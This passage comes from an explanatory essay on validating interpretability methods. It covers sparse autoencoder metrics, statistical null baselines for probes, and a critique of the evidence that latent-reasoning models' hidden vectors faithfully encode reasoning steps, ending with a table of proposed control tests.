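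At its standard setting, TPP was unrelated to SAE quality. Its correlation with quality was higher (0.42) on tasks about rare features, even though the SAEs weren't expected to learn those features. SCR looks acceptable at N = 10, but it ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. At N = 500, better SAEs tended to get lower SCR scores. Chanin recommends abandoning both metrics.

But SCR and TPP scores had both dropped to almost zero when Chanin shuffled an SAE's directions, while sparse probing scores did not change. A metric can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a single test isn't enough to validate it.

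The 113-dataset version of probing was the most reliable overall. The usual version averages over only five datasets, so one unusual dataset can noticeably shift the result. The larger version also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to penalise large probe weights, which makes its scores less sensitive to how researchers train the probes. In the comparison of four SAEs, the larger version separated them better than any other metric except the reconstruction scores.

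However, adding datasets can't fix probing tasks that are too easy. In the test with planted features, almost every trained SAE exceeded 99 percent accuracy on simple probing tasks, although their average similarity to the planted directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

### Interpretations as statistical estimates

Neuroscientists had a similar problem in 2009, when a team put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If 1,000 regions contain only noise and each has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, about 50 will appear to respond.

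In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability has the same weakness and a deeper one. They propose treating an interpretation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. The basic test calculates a p-value the same way as the shuffling test for CKA, but the researcher can randomise the model as well as the data, for example by applying the method to copies of the model with random weights. Twenty such null models are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. Some nulls take little compute to make because they need no retraining.

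What a positive result means depends on the baseline. Randomising all the model's weights tests whether training made a difference. Keeping the token vectors and randomising the later layers tests whether those layers add anything beyond what the token vectors contain. Shuffling the labels tests whether a probe's success depends on them.

Méloux and colleagues compared three kinds of probe on trained models with the same probes on models with random weights. Probes for positive or negative sentiment in film reviews beat random guessing at every layer of BERT, but they weren't significantly better at any layer than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers. The third kind of probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. The token vectors alone gave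 an R² of about 0.45. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38, while the trained layers improved it slightly, so by the last layers the trained model was well above the random baseline.

In the sentiment test, words such as "awful" already reveal much of the sentiment, and enough of that information passes through the random layers for a probe to use. The probe's accuracy therefore isn't evidence of anything BERT learned, although the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about sentiment. For a claim about what BERT computes, the relevant baseline is a model with random layers, because random guessing is far too easy to beat.

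Beating a null is also a low bar, because many incompatible interpretations may beat it equally well. To make this problem explicit, Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to state which questions about the model an interpretation should answer, which kinds of interpretation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. The quality of an interpretation e is then its average error:

L(e) = average over questions q of D(the model's answer to q, the answer e predicts)

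D measures how far apart the two answers are. If every question is about the result of a swap, and D is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one, then interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e).

A small example shows why the choice of test questions matters. Components A and B both copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. If we only test predictions of the model's output for each input, "only A matters", "only B matters" and "both matter" are equally accurate. Preferring the simplest interpretation still leaves a tie between the first two. Now set A to 1 when the input is 0. The model outputs 1, but someone who believes that only B matters would predict 0. The same test on B rules out "only A matters", so "both matter" is the only correct interpretation of the three.

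If one of the candidate interpretations is exactly right, adding more tests can only reduce the number that fit perfectly. But in a large model, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the remaining candidates. Until someone finds those interventions, Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report every interpretation that fits.

Méloux and colleagues argue that many of the improvements to interpretability methods so far, such as random baselines and limits on how flexible a probe can be, are in effect statistical remedies. This is their reply to the objection that interpretability needs better methods more than it needs statistics. Their framework exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. It can't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a preferred interpretation, but it would make that choice visible to readers.

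### How far planted answers carry over

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower bound. The planted features are fixed directions that add together, as SAEs assume, so an SAE design that fails on the benchmark is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing does not show that a design will work on a real model, since the model may represent some things in other ways.

Results can also depend heavily on how the artificial data is built. TopK's recovery rate fell from 99.9 to 43 percent when Korznikov and colleagues made some features rarer than others. Their features were also independent, unlike concepts in text, where "doctor" and "hospital" tend to occur together. TopK still came first when they repeated the comparison on SynthSAEBench, which includes such correlations, so the ranking was more stable than the recovery rates.

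Changing the artificial data can also change how well a metric tracks SAE quality. Chanin tested SCR at its standard setting on three variations of the data. Its correlation with SAE quality was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more, but −0.10 when features were active 1.5 times as often. Each variation had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are imprecise. Even so, it is risky to assume that a metric validated on one set of planted features will work on another, let alone on a language model.

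There is some evidence that the artificial data resemble real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that SAEs trained on their data have several of the same problems as SAEs trained on language models, including good reconstruction with poor features and weak probing results. However, data unlike real activations could cause these problems too.

Planted features also can't test every metric. Chanin couldn't use them to check label scores, which require text for a judge to read, or causal editing, which requires a model whose answers can change. Transformers built to follow a known algorithm do produce answers, so they are suitable for testing interventions. But a model trained on ordinary text may not organise its calculations as neatly.

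## A worked case that combines CKA scores and interventions

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that reason through a short series of hidden vectors instead of writing out the steps. It concludes that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written reasoning steps, and supports this with a CKA score, a linear map, a token readout and several interventions.

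### Six vectors in place of written steps

A model that writes out its reasoning converts its last layer's activation into a token, then reads that token as its next input. A hidden-reasoning model uses the activation itself as the next input. The models in this study do this six times, then write the answer in ordinary text.

Chang and colleagues used two existing training methods. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning steps, then replaces those steps with hidden vectors in stages. CODI trains one model to reason both in written steps and in hidden vectors, and pulls the two sets of activations together at one key token. The researchers applied both methods to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which then correctly answered 42 to 62 percent of the test questions in GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems.

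For comparison with the vectors, they ran an equivalent model on the correct written solutions to 1,000 problems and saved the last-layer activation at the end of each step. The six vectors don't match the steps of a solution one-to-one, so they averaged a small block of neighbouring vectors for each step.

### What the similarity scores leave open

Chang and colleagues call the CKA score between the averaged vectors and the written steps strong, but they give no baseline for it. They use the uncorrected formula, which counts each step's similarity to itself, and report a batch size of 64 steps in an appendix. If they applied the formula to each batch, two independent sets of vectors spread equally over 4,096 dimensions would score 4,096/(64 + 4,096) ≈ 0.98.

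Real activations have fewer effective dimensions. With five in each representation, shuffled batches of 64 would have an average CKA score of only 5/63 ≈ 0.08, and with 30 the average would be 0.48. The same score could therefore be strong evidence or no evidence. The chance level also depends on how the researchers calculated the score. Averaging the scores of many batches would leave it unchanged, while calculating one score from all the steps would lower it. The paper doesn't specify which method they used, so only a shuffled baseline can show how much of the score is due to chance.

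It is also unclear which steps were compared. The main text describes comparing the same step across problems, while the appendix describes a sample of steps. If the sample mixes early and late steps, both representations may mostly reflect how far the solution has progressed. Suppose each representation consists of one number for the step's position and one for its content, and position has three times the standard deviation of content. CKA would be 81/82 ≈ 0.99 even if the two contents were uncorrelated. An ordinary shuffle would also break the match on position, so its score would be low and 0.99 would look impressive by comparison. Shuffling only among steps at the same position would preserve that match in the baseline.

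Comparing with another model can also help in interpreting a CKA score. *CausalFlip* (2026) compares models trained to answer causal questions immediately, after written reasoning, or after implicit reasoning. On one set of questions, linear CKA was 0.989 between the implicit-reasoning and written-reasoning models, and 0.476 between the implicit-reasoning and immediate-answer models. The gap between the two scores is more informative than 0.989 alone.

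The linear map has similar problems. Chang and colleagues trained it to turn each averaged vector into the activation for the matching written step, which raised the cosine similarity by 0.61 compared with using no map. Using no map is a weak baseline because the two kinds of activation may represent the same information in different directions. A constant guess would be a better baseline. If the activations for written steps share a component of length 2 and differ only by perpendicular components of length 1, guessing the shared component every time gives a cosine similarity of 2/√5 ≈ 0.89 without using the averaged vectors.

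The map could also have overfitted. It has about 17 million weights for activations of 4,096 numbers, but 1,000 problems provide only a few thousand pairs to train it on. The paper doesn't mention testing the map on problems held out from training.

In the token readout, the researchers passed the averaged vectors through the model's output layer and checked the top-scoring token against the written step. They compare the readout's accuracy of 0.38 with random guessing, which is a weak baseline because a random choice among more than 100,000 tokens is almost never right. Maths solutions also reuse the same digits and symbols, and a number can appear in a readout because it was in the question, without any calculation.

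Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, designed a stricter test for smaller Coconut and CODI models. They searched the readouts for a complete solution, with every number appearing before the result it leads to, and ran the same search for solutions to other problems with the same number of steps. When the models answered correctly, the search found a correct solution in up to 65 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the model, and it found one less often when they answered incorrectly.

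That last comparison would also help in Chang and colleagues' study. Their written steps come from correct solutions, but the models got roughly half the problems wrong. If the vectors are faithful to the model's own reasoning, they should on average match the correct steps less well on problems the model goes on to get wrong. An equally good match on both kinds of problem would count against the interpretation.

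### What the interventions show

Chang and colleagues then changed the vectors and recorded how often the answer changed. They also measured the average change in the log probability of a target answer.

| Intervention | Answers changed | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the vectors | 10.7% | −0.15 |
| Keep only the first vector | 8.7% | −0.12 |
| Turn an early vector towards one from a similar training problem | 21.5% | +0.85 |
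| Edit an early vector along the gradient towards the correct answer | 24.1% | +1.02 |
| Transplant the vectors from another problem | 2.5% | −0.05 |
| Transplant the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% | −4.51 |

Removing every vector left almost 90 percent of answers unchanged, so the vectors weren't necessary for most of these problems. The model may still use the vectors when they are present and reach the same answer another way when they are removed.

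The paper calls the early vectors "causal hubs", partly because fewer answers change as more of the initial vectors are kept. That would also happen if all six vectors mattered equally. Keeping the first vector reduces the share of answers that change by 2.0 of the 10.7 percentage points, close to the 1.8 we'd expect if each contributed equally. A better test would remove one vector at a time and compare the effects.

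The transplant result is the hardest to reconcile with the paper's conclusion. If the vectors contained reasoning steps that the model relied on, replacing them with steps from the wrong problem should do at least as much harm as removing them. Instead, the transplanted vectors changed only 2.5 percent of answers, less than a quarter as many as removal did. One explanation is that the model needs something in those six positions but depends little on what it is. Another is that the model relies on the question when the vectors conflict with it. Either way, the result gives little support to the idea that the vectors carry a plan from one problem to another.

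Chang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that hidden vectors transfer plans better than written text does. They cite a directional score of 48.3 percent for hidden vectors and 30.0 percent for written reasoning, but they don't define the score. If it is the share of changed answers that became the other problem's answer, then about 1.2 percent of all answers became the other problem's answer with hidden vectors (0.025 × 0.483) and 28.5 percent did with written reasoning (0.95 × 0.30). If it is the share of all cases that moved in the other answer's direction, 48.3 percent is about chance level.

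The gradient edit had the largest effect of any change to the vectors, but the researchers calculated it from the correct answer. For a loss L and a vector z, a small step of length ε against the gradient changes the loss by approximately

−ε‖∇L‖

so it makes the correct answer more likely whenever the gradient isn't zero. This would work on any activation that influences the output, whatever it represents. The 24.1 percent figure shows that the influence is large enough to change many answers. It doesn't show that the edited vector stands for a particular reasoning step.

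The paper reports no random edits of the same size. Such edits would show whether direction matters, but random directions are an easy baseline to beat when the edits are small. Applying the same gradient method to an ordinary token in the question would be more informative. If that changed just as many answers, the effect would not be specific to the hidden vectors.

Chang and colleagues also used edits based on their findings to improve accuracy, and they regard the gains as strong validation of their interpretation. Five kinds of edit raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points across all the models and datasets. They say they chose the settings on separate validation problems, but the accuracies in their tuning results for Qwen3-8B match the test results exactly, at 50.4 percent without an edit and 52.2 percent with the gradient edit. They kept the same settings for the other models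 and datasets, so tuning is unlikely to explain all the gains. However, the five edits are based on three different ideas about the vectors and helped by similar amounts, so it is hard to credit the gains to any one idea.

### Results from models with more controls

*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports several of the missing controls, mostly on GPT-2 Small. One control model followed Coconut's training schedule but used learned filler tokens in place of Coconut's hidden vectors, so it never fed its activations back in. Intermediate results were easier to decode from this model than from CODI. Decoding a step from a hidden vector is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons by passing such vectors along.

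Removing the vectors had a much larger effect in these small models than in Chang and colleagues' study. On GSM8K, accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent for Coconut and from 41.8 to 25.6 percent for CODI. But removing them raised accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent in a version of Coconut trained on the stages in a less regular order. On a task about following links in a graph, Coconut scored 98.0 percent with the vectors and 97.8 percent without. Whether a model needs its hidden vectors evidently depends on the task and the training.

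Aswal and colleagues also tested random edits. For each vector, they compared the directions to which the loss was most sensitive with the same number of random directions. On the maths problems, deleting the sensitive directions lowered accuracy and deleting random ones had no effect, which is good evidence that the model was using something specific. But amplifying either kind changed answers at similar rates. A strong enough edit can change an answer whatever it targets. In Chang and colleagues' accuracy experiments, the gradient edit was only a fifth of the vector's length, so the problem may be smaller there, but confirming that would require a control with random edits.

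Other studies of these methods have reached different conclusions. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes Coconut's hidden vectors as uninterpretable placeholders that resist perturbation, which fits the transplant result well. *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* (Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues) reports more interpretable vectors in a small CODI model, which stored the two intermediate values of three-step problems in the third and fifth of its six vectors. These findings can all be right, since they concern different models.

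Chang and colleagues can fairly claim that the hidden vectors influence the answers of the models they tested, that small edits to the vectors can steer those answers, and that tokens from the written steps can be read from the vectors more often than chance would predict. Their evidence leaves open whether the vectors faithfully encode reasoning steps, because most of the tests that could have refuted this are missing.

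### The missing tests

Dilgren and Wiegreffe advise checking that a task needs the hidden vectors before studying what the vectors mean. If removing the vectors changes nothing, as on the graph task, a vector may play no part in the model's usual answer even if it can be interpreted.

The next step would be to repeat the CKA, mapping and token tests with mismatched pairs, matching each hidden vector with a written step from another problem. The step should come from the same position in a problem with the same number of steps, so that neither property could explain a better match for the real pairs. The linear map should be trained from scratch on the mismatched pairs and tested on new problems, just as the real map should be. These tests would take little compute because the language model needs no retraining.

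The strongest test would be to swap part of a hidden vector between two problems and check whether the model gives the answer we predict. In one of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku. She completes 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus, so she spends 30 + 40 = 70 minutes on them. Suppose that in a second problem the crosswords take 60 minutes and the sudokus 20, for a total of 80. If part of the hidden vector encodes the time spent on crosswords, swapping that part from the second problem into the first should change the model's answer to 60 + 40 = 100.

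An answer of 70 would mean the swap had no effect, and 80 would suggest that it transferred the final answer instead of the intermediate step. The predicted answer, 100, matches neither problem's original answer, so a model is unlikely to produce it just because the swap made the second problem's answer more probable. Repeating the test on many pairs would give an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

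The researcher would also have to let the model recalculate the later vectors after the swap. These depend on the earlier vectors, so if left unchanged, they may still contain the old value and restore the answer of 70. Comparing the results with and without recalculation would show how much of the effect passes through the later vectors. Even with a high IIA, the edit might have activated a pathway the model doesn't normally use, so the edited vectors should also stay close to ones that occur naturally.

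| Claim | Metric | Baseline | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors and written steps arrange problems alike | Debiased CKA | Steps shuffled among problems at the same position | The score is within the range of the shuffled scores |
| A written step is recoverable from the vectors | Cosine similarity after a linear map, on new problems | A constant guess, and a map trained on mismatched steps | The real map does no better than either |
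| The vectors contain the tokens of a specific step | Accuracy of the top token | Steps from other problems of the same length | Mismatched steps score as high |
| The model uses what the vectors contain | Loss of accuracy when the contents change | Random edits of equal size | Vectors from other problems do no more harm than the random edits |
| One vector carries a specific step | IIA on new problems | Swaps along random directions, with edits of equal size | The predicted answer is no more common than in the baseline |
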